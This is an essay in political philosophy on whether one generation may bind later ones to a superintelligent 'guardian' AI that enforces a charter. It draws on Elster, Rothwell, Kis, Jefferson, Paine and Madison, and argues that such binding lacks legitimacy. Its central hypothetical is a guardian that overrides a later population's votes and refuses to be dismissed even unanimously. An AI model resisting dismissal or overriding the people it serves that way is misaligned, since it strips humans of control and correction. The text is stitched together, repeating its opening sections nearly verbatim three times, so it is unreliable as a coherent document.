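# Binding later generations to a superintelligent guardian without their consent

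## The arrangement, and why self-binding does not justify it

Most constitutions entrench some rules, making them harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. Amendment, where allowed, usually requires a supermajority, a referendum, a special assembly or, in federal states, the agreement of the regions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*, limited government arguably depends on some such device, since a ruler who could lift a limit at will would hardly be limited. But entrenched rules outlast the people who wrote them, which is an old complaint against them. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government can rest on the consent of the governed when a constitutional convention has pre-empted the consent of everyone who came later.

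A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would make a much stronger kind of entrenchment possible. An override precommitment is a standing arrangement, adopted now, that authorises a superintelligence, called the guardian, to refuse or reverse specified later human decisions. The successors are the people who live under the arrangement after everyone who adopted it has died. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay on developments that could fix the course of history for a very long time, includes a similar arrangement, in which decision-makers write a constitution for an institution and give an advanced AI the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. The essay is not confident that this will happen but considers it likely enough to be worth preparing for. AI developers and governments now say they want the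 opposite, continued human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future", and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported a similar call from Xi Jinping eleven days earlier.

An override precommitment raises three separate questions. The first is whether it would work, meaning that the guardian would still be enforcing the same rules a century later, in the sense their makers intended. The second is whether it would be good for the people living under it. The third is whether anyone has the right to impose it. This is a question about legitimacy, the moral right to exercise power over people, as distinct from the ability to do so. Answering yes to the first two questions does not settle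 the third. If a stranger took over your bank account and invested the money well, the scheme would have worked and you would be richer, but you could still ask what right they had to do it. Western political philosophy has mostly tied legitimacy to consent. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on constitutions as commitments, divides consent theories into those that require people actually to consent and those that ask whether they would or should consent, given the reasons that apply to them.

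### The charter

An invented case helps to isolate the question of right. Suppose that every living adult votes for a charter. Nobody is coerced into it and nobody is on the losing side. The charter appoints a guardian and gives it four instructions:

- The rights clause: block any decision to kill, enslave or disenfranchise anyone.
- The irreversibility clause: block any decision whose effects still later people could not undo.
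- The contested-values clause: block any attempt to redesign human nature.
- The no-dismissal clause: refuse any request to dissolve the arrangement, whoever makes it.

Assume also that the guardian works exactly as its makers intended. After 120 years, everyone who voted for the charter is dead. The successors have argued for three decades about whether parents may have children who lack the capacity for jealousy, and they vote four to one to allow it. The guardian refuses under the contested-values clause. They then vote to dismiss the guardian, and it refuses that too.

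The second refusal goes beyond ordinary entrenchment, which protects a limit from the officials it limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those officials from the people as a whole, in whom many theorists place ultimate authority, and suggests that a constitution neither can nor should be entrenched against the people. The no-dismissal clause is entrenched against the people, since even a unanimous vote cannot lift it.

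### The Ulysses model

The familiar defence of such constraints comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors throw themselves into the sea. On Circe's advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. *Ulysses and the Rent-Seekers* reproduces a retelling in which he orders the crew not to release him, whatever he says or does, until the ship has passed the island.

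In the Ulysses model, a constraint is justified because a clear-headed agent imposes it on himself to guard against a lapse he foresees. Kis sets out the reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). At t1, the agent is calm and lucid. He foresees that at a later time, t2, temptation or fear will cloud his judgement and defeat his will, so he authorises someone else to block what he will then try to do. He identifies with his decision at t1 and disowns the one he expects to make at t2, so the constraint helps him do what he really wants.

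If the crew could decide for themselves when to tie and untie him, Ulysses would be ruled by his sailors instead of his passions. He avoids this by giving them precise orders that leave them nothing to decide. Once they have passed the island, the crew unties him and he makes his own decisions again. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza's remark that Ulysses afterwards had the good sense to thank his comrades for disobeying him.

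The charter would fit this model badly even if its authors were still alive. The rights clause comes closest, because a frightened population might well vote to enslave some of its members, and a ban on slavery is about as precise as an order of this sort can be. But the vote on jealousy came after thirty years of argument, and nothing in the case suggests that the successors were less lucid than the people who wrote the charter, only that they disagreed with them. The irreversibility clause requires someone to judge which effects later people could undo, which gives the guardian far more discretion than any of Ulysses' sailors had. The no-dismissal clause removes the release that Ulysses could expect once his ship had passed the Sirens.

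Self-binding depends above all on there being a single agent, and that condition fails once the people who instructed the guardian have died. Pelc (2026) opens *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, with a question he puts to graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? They know because Ulysses told them beforehand, and he was entitled to do so because both were the same man. The guardian in year 120 also faces two sets of wishes, but they belong to different people, a dead population and a living one that never gave it any orders.

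### Elster's retraction

Many writers have nevertheless applied the model to politics. Rothwell's examples include an American senator who in 1871 compared constitutions to chains that men put on in their sane moments, and Friedrich Hayek, who used the image of Peter sober binding Peter drunk. Another is Samuel Freeman, in whose social contract version free and equal citizens make the precommitment together.

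In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster tentatively extended the idea of self-binding from individuals to electorates. He wrote mainly about individuals with weak wills, and he set conditions for what counts as self-binding. The agent must act at one time to make a certain decision more likely at a later time. The act must also set up a causal process in the outside world, because a smoker who merely resolves to be strong is relying on the will he expects to fail. Elster then briefly suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". He was already uneasy about applying this across generations. He observed that each generation would like to bind its successors while staying free of its predecessors, and he concluded that no generation has an obligation to feel bound by the one before or a legitimate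 right to bind the one after.

In 2000 he called the suggestion about elections a mistake, since no electorate had ever done anything of the kind. He also gave two reasons, both of which Rothwell quotes, for doubting the whole analogy: constitutions "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding", and they may lack the power to bind anyone.

The worry about binding others rests on a contrast between persons and societies. Elster thought that one part of a person can plan for the long term and hold the impulsive parts in check. But "Society has neither an ego nor an id," as he put it, and no part of it has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest. It contains groups that want different things, and the group that happened to write the constitution is one of them.

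The worry about weak bonds is that a society may be unable to enforce them on itself. An individual can entrust his will to something outside himself, but almost nothing stands outside a society. Elster allowed an exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, though even these can only discourage a society from breaking its commitments. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) uses Germany's Basic Law as an example. Article 79 puts certain fundamental articles beyond amendment, but Sánchez-Cuenca argues that Article 79 can itself be amended, and that the whole constitution becomes void if enough people decide that it is.

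A guardian would remove this second worry. It would be the outside enforcer that Elster thought societies lacked, and it would satisfy his conditions for binding more fully than any constitution has. For the same reason, it would make the first worry worse. People under an inherited constitution still have a way out, however ugly and difficult, and I suspect this is a large part of why people tolerate inherited constitutions.

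## The arrangement, and why self-binding does not justify it

Most constitutions entrench some of their rules, making them harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. Where change is possible, it usually requires a supermajority, a referendum, a special assembly or, in federal states, the agreement of the regions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*, limited government arguably depends on entrenchment, since a ruler who could lift a limit at will would hardly be under one. But people have long objected that entrenched rules outlast those who wrote them. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government can rest on the consent of the governed when a constitutional convention has pre-empted the consent of everyone who came later.

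A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would make a much stronger kind of entrenchment possible. An override precommitment is a standing arrangement, adopted now, that authorises a superintelligence, the guardian, to refuse or reverse specified later human decisions. The successors are the people who live under the arrangement after everyone who adopted it has died. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement among the developments that could fix the course of history for a very long time. Decision-makers set up an institution with a constitution, then give an advanced AI the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. The essay is not confident that such developments will happen but considers them likely enough to be worth steering. AI developers and governments now say they want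 the opposite, continued human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future", and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported a similar call from Xi Jinping eleven days earlier.

An override precommitment raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether it would work, meaning that the guardian would still be enforcing the same rules a century later, in the sense their makers intended. The second is whether it would be good for the people living under it. The third is whether anyone has the right to impose it. This is a question about legitimacy, the moral right to exercise power over people, as distinct from the ability to do so. An arrangement could work and do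 good but still lack legitimacy. If a stranger took over your bank account and invested the money brilliantly, you would be richer, but you could still ask what right they had to do it. Western political philosophers have mostly tied legitimacy to consent. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral dissertation on constitutions as commitments, divides consent theories into those that require people actually to consent and those that ask whether they would or should consent, given the reasons that apply to them.

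### The charter

An invented case helps to isolate the question of right. Suppose that every living adult votes for a charter. Nobody votes under threat, and nobody ends up on the losing side. The charter appoints a guardian and gives it four instructions:

- The rights clause: block any decision to kill, enslave or disenfranchise anyone.
- The irreversibility clause: block any decision whose effects still later people could not undo.
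- The contested-values clause: block any attempt to redesign human nature.
- The no-dismissal clause: refuse any request to dissolve the arrangement, whoever makes it.

Assume also that the guardian works exactly as its makers intended. After 120 years, everyone who voted for the charter is dead. Their successors have argued for three decades about whether parents may have children who cannot feel jealousy, and they vote four to one to allow it. The guardian refuses to permit it, under the contested-values clause. They then vote to dismiss the guardian, and it refuses that too.

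The no-dismissal clause goes further than ordinary entrenchment, which protects a limit from the officials it limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those officials from the people as a whole, in whom many theorists place ultimate authority, and suggests that entrenchment neither can nor should bind the people themselves. The no-dismissal clause does bind them, since even a unanimous vote cannot lift it.

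### The Ulysses model

The familiar defence of such constraints comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors throw themselves into the sea, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. In the retelling reproduced in *Ulysses and the Rent-Seekers*, he orders them not to release him until they have passed the island, whatever he might say or do.

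In the Ulysses model, a constraint is justified because a clear-headed agent imposes it on himself to guard against a lapse he foresees. As Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the agent is calm and lucid now but foresees that temptation or fear will later cloud his judgement and defeat his will, so he authorises someone else to block what he will then try to do. He identifies with the decision he makes now and disowns the one he expects to make later, so the constraint helps him live by his own considered judgement.

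If the crew could decide for themselves when to tie and untie him, Ulysses would have swapped the rule of his passions for the rule of his sailors. He avoids that by giving them precise orders that leave them nothing to decide. Once the ship has passed the island, the crew unties him and he makes his own decisions again. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Spinoza's remark that Ulysses later had the good sense to thank his comrades for refusing to untie him.

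The charter fits this model badly, even setting aside that the people who wrote it are dead. The rights clause comes closest, because a frightened population might well vote to enslave some of its members, and a ban on slavery is about as precise as an order of this sort can be. But the successors voted on jealousy after thirty years of argument. They disagreed with the people who wrote the charter, and nothing in the case suggests that they were less lucid. The irreversibility clause requires someone to judge which effects later people could undo, which gives the guardian far more discretion than any of Ulysses' sailors had. Under the no-dismissal clause, later generations also cannot be released from the arrangement, as Ulysses could be from his ropes.

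The deaths then remove the single agent on which the model most depends. Pelc's essay *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), which shares its title with Elster's book, opens with a question he puts to graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Under the model, they know because Ulysses told them beforehand, and he was entitled to tell them because he was both men. The guardian in year 120 also has two sets of wishes before it, but one comes from a dead population and the other from a living population that never gave the guardian its orders.

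### Elster's retraction

Many writers have nevertheless applied the self-binding model to politics. Rothwell's examples include an American senator who in 1871 compared constitutions to chains that men put on in their sane moments; Friedrich Hayek, who described Peter sober binding Peter drunk; and Samuel Freeman, in whose social contract version free and equal citizens make the precommitment together.

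The political theorist Jon Elster tentatively linked individual self-binding to politics in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His main subject was the individual with a weak will. To count as self-binding, he argued, an action must make a certain later decision more likely, and must do so by setting up some causal process in the outside world. A smoker who merely resolves to be strong does not meet the second condition, because he is relying on the very will that he expects to fail. In about a paragraph, Elster also suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". But he observed that each generation would like to bind its successors while staying free of its predecessors. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by earlier ones, and no legitimate right to bind those who come after.

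In 2000 he called the suggestion about elections a mistake, since no electorate had ever done anything of the kind. He also gave two reasons, which Rothwell quotes, for doubting the wider analogy: constitutions "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding", and they may lack the power to bind anyone.

The worry about binding others rests on a contrast between persons and societies. Elster thought that one part of a person can plan for the long term and hold the impulsive parts in check. "Society has neither an ego nor an id," he wrote, and no part of it has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest. It contains groups that want different things, and the group that happened to write the constitution is one of them.

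The worry about weak bonds is that almost nothing outside a society can enforce them, whereas an individual can entrust his will to something outside himself. Elster allowed an exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, but even these can only discourage a society from breaking a commitment. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca 1997) gives the example of Germany's Basic Law. Its Article 79 puts certain fundamental articles beyond amendment, but Sánchez-Cuenca argues that Article 79 can itself be amended, and that a constitution may become void if enough people decide that it is.

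A guardian would enforce the commitment. It is the outside power that Elster thought societies lacked, and it could meet his conditions for binding more fully than any constitution has. But this also makes the worry about binding others worse, because the successors have no way out. People who live under an inherited constitution do have one, however ugly and difficult, and much of their tolerance for the constitution probably depends on that. Sánchez-Cuenca also describes a relevant trade-off. Giving an agent more autonomy makes the commitment more credible, but it also makes the agent more likely to use its power against the person who gave it. Under the charter, the people who accepted that risk will have died before most of it arises.

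### Attempts to repair the model

Kis tries to save the analogy by loosening it. Many theorists regard the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's attack on the model as decisive, and Kis accepts its main premise, that citizens who disagree in good faith are not suffering a lapse. But he argues that a people may have reason to bind itself to whichever procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions, even if nobody expects a lapse. He adds that the orders need not be exact, provided that the people who grant the authority keep some other form of control over those who receive it. Kis hopes to defend parliaments and constitutional courts this way, since both use their own judgement.

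Kis's revision seems unlikely to help the charter. He still counts a community as self-governing only if its citizens ultimately control their officials. The adopters are dead. Their successors could in principle control the guardian, but the no-dismissal clause is meant to prevent that. His revision also requires a single collective subject that both grants the power and lives under it, and after 120 years it is doubtful that the adopters and their successors form one.

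Some theorists claim that a people is one agent over time, made up of past, present and perhaps future members, so that the charter would be humanity binding itself. Ronald Dworkin compared citizens to members of a team, who share in its victories and defeats even when their own efforts made no difference. Waldron replied that this strains the ideas of self and autonomy on which precommitment relies, and Rothwell, who is sympathetic to precommitment, also finds it a weak defence. Elster's point about the ego and the id also applies. Even if humanity were a single agent, nothing would show that it was clear-headed in the year of the charter and delirious in year 120. If the view fails, as these objections suggest, the successors are a different party from the adopters and never agreed to the charter.

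### Commitment without choice

Rothwell's own proposal does not require later generations to have agreed. She argues that both sides of the debate have assumed that the committed party must impose a real commitment on itself. She calls this the agent-dependent condition and rejects it. In her view, people have natural commitments, which follow from facts such as the helplessness of human infants, and social commitments, which come from collective practices. A society creates categories such as citizen or defendant, and whoever falls into one has the commitments that go with it. Individuals choose only whether to complete these commitments, break them or find a way to undo them.

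On this account, a constitution constrains people in roughly the way a promise does. If I promise not to eat the last piece of cake, I can still eat it, but doing so would now be wrong. Similarly, a constitution changes the significance of what a state does, and it can do so even if no one now alive helped write it. The successors would therefore have commitments under the charter simply because they were born while it was in force.

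I think this justifies calling the arrangement a "commitment" but doesn't establish a right to bind later generations, and Rothwell comes close to conceding that.

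## The arrangement, and why self-binding does not justify it

Most constitutions entrench some rules, making them harder to change than ordinary law or impossible to change. They usually do this by requiring a supermajority, a referendum, a special assembly or, in federal states, the agreement of the regions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*, limited government arguably depends on some such device, since a ruler who could lift a limit at will would hardly be bound by it. But entrenched rules outlast the people who wrote them, and people have long objected to this. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government can rest on the consent of the governed when a constitutional convention has pre-empted the consent of later generations.

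A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would make a much stronger kind of entrenchment possible. An override precommitment is a standing arrangement, adopted now, that authorises a superintelligence to refuse or reverse specified later human decisions. The superintelligence that holds this power is the guardian. The successors are the people who live under the arrangement after everyone who adopted it has died. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay on developments that could fix the course of history for a very long time, describes a similar arrangement. Decision-makers set up an institution with a constitution, then give an advanced AI the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. The essay treats such developments as uncertain, but likely enough to be worth steering. AI developers and governments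 now profess the opposite aim, continued human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported a similar call from Xi Jinping eleven days earlier.

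An override precommitment raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it would work, meaning that the guardian would still be enforcing the same rules a century later, in the sense their makers intended. The second is whether it would be good for the people living under it. The third is whether anyone has the right to impose it. This is a question of legitimacy, the moral right to exercise power over people, as distinct from the ability to do so. An arrangement could work and do good and still lack legitimacy. If a stranger took over your bank account and invested the money brilliantly, you would be richer, but you could still ask what right they had to do it. Western political philosophy has mostly tied legitimacy to consent. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral dissertation on constitutions as commitments, divides consent theories into those that require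 actual consent and those that ask whether people would or should consent, given the reasons that apply to them.

### The charter

An invented case helps to isolate the question of right. Suppose that every living adult votes for a charter. Nobody votes under threat, and nobody ends up on the losing side. The charter appoints a guardian and gives it four instructions:

- The rights clause: block any decision to kill, enslave or disenfranchise anyone.
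- The irreversibility clause: block any decision whose effects still later people could not undo.
- The contested-values clause: block any attempt to redesign human nature.
- The no-dismissal clause: refuse any request to dissolve the arrangement, whoever makes it.

Assume also that the guardian works exactly as its makers intended. A hundred and twenty years later, everyone who voted for the charter is dead. After three decades of argument, the successors vote four to one to let parents have children who lack the capacity for jealousy. The guardian refuses under the contested-values clause. They then vote to dismiss the guardian, and it refuses that as well.

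The no-dismissal clause goes beyond ordinary entrenchment, which protects a limit from the officials it limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those officials from the people as a whole, in whom many theorists place ultimate authority, and suggests that entrenchment neither can nor should hold against the people themselves. The clause is entrenched against the people, since even a unanimous vote cannot lift it.

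### The Ulysses model

The familiar defence of such constraints comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors throw themselves into the sea. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast. In the retelling that *Ulysses and the Rent-Seekers* reproduces, he orders them not to release him until they have passed the island, whatever he says or does.

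In the Ulysses model, a constraint is justified because a clear-headed agent imposes it on himself to guard against a lapse he foresees. Kis sets out the reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). At an earlier time, t1, the agent is calm and lucid. He foresees that at a later time, t2, temptation or fear will cloud his judgement and defeat his will, so he authorises someone else to block what he will then try to do. He identifies with the decision he makes at t1 and disowns the one he expects to make at t2, so the constraint helps him live by his own considered judgement.

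If the crew could decide for themselves when to tie and untie Ulysses, he would be ruled by his sailors instead of his passions. He avoids this by giving them precise orders that leave them nothing to decide. Once they have passed the island, the crew unties him and he makes his own decisions again. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Elster (2000) quotes Spinoza as saying that Ulysses later had the good sense to thank his comrades for refusing to untie him.

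The charter would fit this model badly even if its authors were still alive. The rights clause comes closest, because a frightened population might well vote to enslave some of its members, and a ban on slavery is about as precise as an order of this sort can be. The vote on jealousy, by contrast, came after thirty years of argument, and nothing in the case suggests that the successors were less lucid than the charter's authors, only that they disagreed. The irreversibility clause requires someone to judge which effects later people could undo, which gives the guardian far more discretion than Ulysses' sailors had. The no-dismissal clause means that later generations, unlike Ulysses, are never released.

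The deaths then remove the single agent on which the model most depends. Pelc's *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, opens with a question he puts to graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the model, they know because Ulysses told them beforehand, and he had the right to tell them because both men were him. The guardian in year 120 also has two sets of wishes before it, but they belong to different people, a population that has died and a living one that never gave the guardian its orders.

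### Elster's retraction

Many writers have nevertheless applied the model to politics. Rothwell cites several of them, including an American senator, Friedrich Hayek and Samuel Freeman. In 1871 the senator compared constitutions to chains that men put on in their sane moments. Hayek used the image of Peter sober binding Peter drunk. In Freeman's social contract version, free and equal citizens make the precommitment together.

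Elster had joined them tentatively in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He wrote mainly about individuals with weak wills, and he set conditions for what counts as self-binding. The agent must act at one time in order to make a certain decision at a later time more likely. The binding must also set up some causal process in the outside world, because a smoker who merely resolves to be strong is relying on the will he expects to fail. Elster then briefly suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". He was already uneasy about binding across generations, observing that each generation would like to bind its successors while staying free of its predecessors. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by earlier ones, and no legitimate right to bind those who come after.

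In 2000 he called the suggestion about elections a mistake, since no electorate had ever done this. He also doubted the wider analogy, in remarks Rothwell quotes, because constitutions "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding" and may lack the power to bind anyone.

The worry about binding others rests on a contrast between persons and societies. Elster thought that one part of a person can plan for the long term and hold the impulsive parts in check. A society, he wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id", and no part of it has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest. It contains groups that want different things, and the group that happened to write the constitution is one of them.

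The worry about weak bonds is that a society has almost nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, whereas an individual can entrust his will to something outside himself. Elster allowed an exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, but even these can only discourage a society from breaking a commitment. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, gives the example of Germany's Basic Law. Article 79 puts certain fundamental articles beyond amendment, but he argues that Article 79 can itself be amended and that a constitution may become void if enough people decide that it is.

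A guardian would provide the outside enforcement that Elster thought societies lacked, and it could meet his conditions for binding more fully than any constitution has. But that also makes the worry about binding others worse, because the successors have no way out. People who live under an inherited constitution do have one, however ugly and difficult, and much of their tolerance for the constitution probably depends on it. Sánchez-Cuenca also describes a relevant trade-off, in which giving an agent more autonomy makes the commitment more credible but also makes the agent more likely to use its power against the person who gave it. Under the charter, most of that risk will arise after the people who accepted it have died.

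### Attempts to repair the model

Kis tries to save the analogy by loosening it. Many theorists regard the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's attack on the model as decisive, and Kis accepts Waldron's point that citizens who disagree in good faith are not suffering a lapse of rationality. But he argues that a people may have reason to bind itself to whichever procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions, even if nobody expects such a lapse. He also argues that the orders need not be exact, provided that the people who grant the authority keep control of those who receive it in some other way. He hopes to use this looser analogy to defend parliaments and constitutional courts, both of which use their own judgement.

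It is hard to see how this could help the charter. The looser model still requires control, and Kis counts a community as self-governing only if its citizens ultimately rule their officials. The adopters are dead and cannot control the guardian, and the no-dismissal clause is there to prevent their successors from controlling it. The revision also needs one collective subject that both grants the power and lives under it, and after 120 years it is in doubt whether the adopters and their successors are one subject.

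Some theorists regard a people as one agent over time, with past, present and perhaps future members, so that the charter would be humanity binding itself. Ronald Dworkin compared citizens to members of a team, who share in its victories and defeats even when their own efforts made no difference. Waldron replied that this strains the ideas of self and autonomy on which precommitment relies, and Rothwell, who is sympathetic to precommitment, also finds it a weak defence. Elster's point about the ego and the id also applies here, since even if humanity were a single agent, there would be no reason to assume that it was thinking clearly in the year of the charter and delirious in year 120. If the view fails, the successors are a different party from the adopters and never agreed to the charter.

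### Commitment without choice

Rothwell's own proposal does not require later generations to have agreed. She argues that both sides of the debate have assumed that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. She calls this the agent-dependent condition and rejects it. In her view, people have natural commitments, which follow from facts such as the helplessness of human infants, and social commitments, which come from collective practices. A society creates categories such as citizen or defendant, and whoever falls into one has the commitments that go with it. Individuals choose only whether to complete these commitments, break them or find a way to undo them.

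On this account, a constitution constrains people roughly as a promise does. Someone who promises not to eat the last piece of cake can still eat it, but doing so would now be wrong. A constitution similarly changes the significance of what a state does, whether or not anyone now alive helped write it. The successors would therefore have commitments under the charter simply because they live in a society where it is in force.

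Rothwell's argument seems to justify only the use of the word "commitment", not the right to bind later generations, and she comes close to conceding this. She writes that constitutional precommitment is, and is meant to be, "democratically illegitimate". She uses "legitimate" in a technical sense that has no moral content. It means "according to standard", whatever the standard, so robbing a bank is a legitimate means of getting money if getting money is the only aim. She even allows that it may be unfair for one generation's chosen constraints to bind the next, but claims that the unfairness does not stop the constraints from being commitments. That may be true, but it would be equally true of a hereditary tyranny. People born under one are subjects, with all that being a subject involves, but it does not follow that the tyrant has any right to rule them.

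Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes committing yourself from committing someone else. He imagines a devout government that writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution. Apart from making the ban hard to repeal, the government has restricted only other people. By contrast, a government that bans its own subsidies to public enterprises has restricted itself. He calls a commitment that falls wholly on others "the sheer exercise of power", though many real commitments do some of both.

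The charter shifts over time from self-binding to exercising power over others. On the day of the vote it is mostly self-binding, since the adults who adopt it give up their power to enslave people, to redesign their descendants and to change their own minds. Only the children have had no say. As the adopters die and others take their place, the share of self-binding falls, reaching zero by year 120, though the text is unchanged. Exercising power over others is not always wrong, since parents and legislatures do it, but it must be justified to the people subject to it. The adopters' willingness to bind themselves cannot justify it to them.

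Rothwell also argues that some limits on political power are conditions of a society's survival, because people who go hungry or suffer blatant injustice for long enough will leave, revolt or die. An argument from survival could support a rule no matter who wrote it. It might justify the charter's ban on killing, but it would be hard to extend to the ban on redesigning human nature unless someone could show that a society which allowed this would collapse. Her account also does not allow for the no-dismissal clause. She writes that the condition on which the crew unties Ulysses is as much a part of the precommitment as the constraint, and she says the same of procedures for amending a constitution. The charter gives the successors no such procedure for ending the guardian's power.

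## Whether successors consent by leaving the arrangement in place

The adopters' willingness to bind themselves gives them no right to bind people born later, but those people might later give their own consent. Nobody now alive voted to ratify the United States Constitution, yet many Americans would say they accept it. Perhaps successors accept the charter in the same way, by living under it for decades and leaving it in place. Philosophers call this tacit consent, which people show by their conduct, such as staying in a country or not objecting to its laws, without stating it. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed about whether tacit consent can make a law binding on the next generation, and much of the later debate starts from their letters.

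### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He wrote from Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution. Most of the letter concerns public debt.

He starts from a premise he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it outright. When a man dies, his claim to his land ends and the land reverts to society. His children or creditors may receive it, but only because society's laws give it to them. If he had a natural right to burden the land after his death, he could borrow against several generations of harvests and spend the money himself, and the land would then belong to the dead.

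Jefferson then extends the argument to a whole generation. A group's rights, he says, can be no more than the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can burden the land after death, all of them together cannot either. A society's laws can make an heir pay his father's debts, but no higher authority can make one generation pay the debts of the last, so one generation is to another "as one independant nation to another".

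To work out when a generation's power ends, Jefferson imagines people who are all born on one day, come of age together at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looks instead for the date by which most of the adults who made a decision will have died. He takes the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, and supposes a society with that many births each year. At any moment it would contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this up to 19 years.

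He argues that the same limit applies to laws, because the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth's produce, and government deals only with persons and property. He concludes that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces one for longer does so by force and not by right. By this rule, the charter lapsed about a century before the successors voted on jealousy. Today's longer lifespans would lengthen the term, but not to 120 years.

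Jefferson expected the reply that each generation can repeal whatever it inherits, so leaving a law in place amounts to passing it again. He answered that a power of repeal is no substitute for an expiry date. The people cannot all assemble, their representatives do not represent them equally, and factions and bribery obstruct change, so a law can survive even when most people want it gone. *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* (Agmon 2016) illustrates a further answer, which the philosopher Michael Otsuka draws from the comparison between generations and nations. Suppose a foreign country declared its laws to be in force in the United States but let Americans repeal them by majority vote. Americans would still deny that those laws had any authority over them, however easy repeal was.

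The step from individuals to groups is open to doubt. Many people think a state may tax and punish although no individual may, and if they are right, a group can have rights that its members lack. Anyone using this against Jefferson would still have to show that those rights include ruling people after every member of the group has died.

Thomas Paine reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *The Rights of Man*. He was answering Edmund Burke, who had quoted a declaration in which the Parliament of 1688 submitted the English people and their descendants to William and Mary for ever. Paine accepted that Parliament could act for the people who had delegated power to it, but argued that it had assumed its power over later people, who did not yet exist to delegate any. He wrote that "Man has no property in man" and that no generation owns the generations that follow.

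Paine accepted ordinary laws from the past more readily than Jefferson did. He thought an old law gets its force from the consent of the living, since they could repeal it and have not, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". But he denied that this reasoning applied to a clause designed to last for ever, because such a clause by its nature rules out consent. The charter would therefore fail his test because of its no-dismissal clause, though it might pass without it.

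He also thought such clauses were void because their makers had no power to carry them out. He mocked the idea of a power that no human power could ever alter, saying it must be "more than human". A superintelligent guardian would be such a power. His objection that the makers had no right to bind later generations would still apply, but those generations could no longer count on the clauses being unenforceable.

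### Madison's replies

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called Jefferson's idea a great one but doubted that it suited the way human affairs run. His objections concern inherited benefits, the continuity of government and the nature of consent, and a defender of the charter could try to use all three.

Madison argued that the living have a title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe a debt that they can repay only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Nations also borrow for the sake of their descendants, for example to repel an invader whose conquest would harm many generations, and Jefferson's limit of 19 years may be too short to repay such a debt. Madison held that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced them, but he admitted that few of the burdens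 nations inherit would meet this standard.

Suppose the guardian has prevented every massacre for 120 years. The successors have gained enormously, and fairness might require them to bear some of the cost of running it. But it is hard to see how a debt for protection against massacre could give the charter's dead adopters authority over whether parents may have children who do not feel jealousy. The successors also cannot turn down the charter, whereas an heir can turn down a bequest if he dislikes its conditions.

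Madison worried that a country whose constitution lapsed on a fixed date might be left with no government. He also thought frequent revision would breed factions and weaken the respect people give a constitution because it is old. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would have less reason to work steadily, and those who wanted to restore the old distribution would fight those who wanted a new one. The charter faces a similar danger, since anyone who hoped to enslave a minority could wait for the guardian's mandate to run out. This is a good reason to keep a protection in force until people decide to change it, but not a reason to forbid them to change it.

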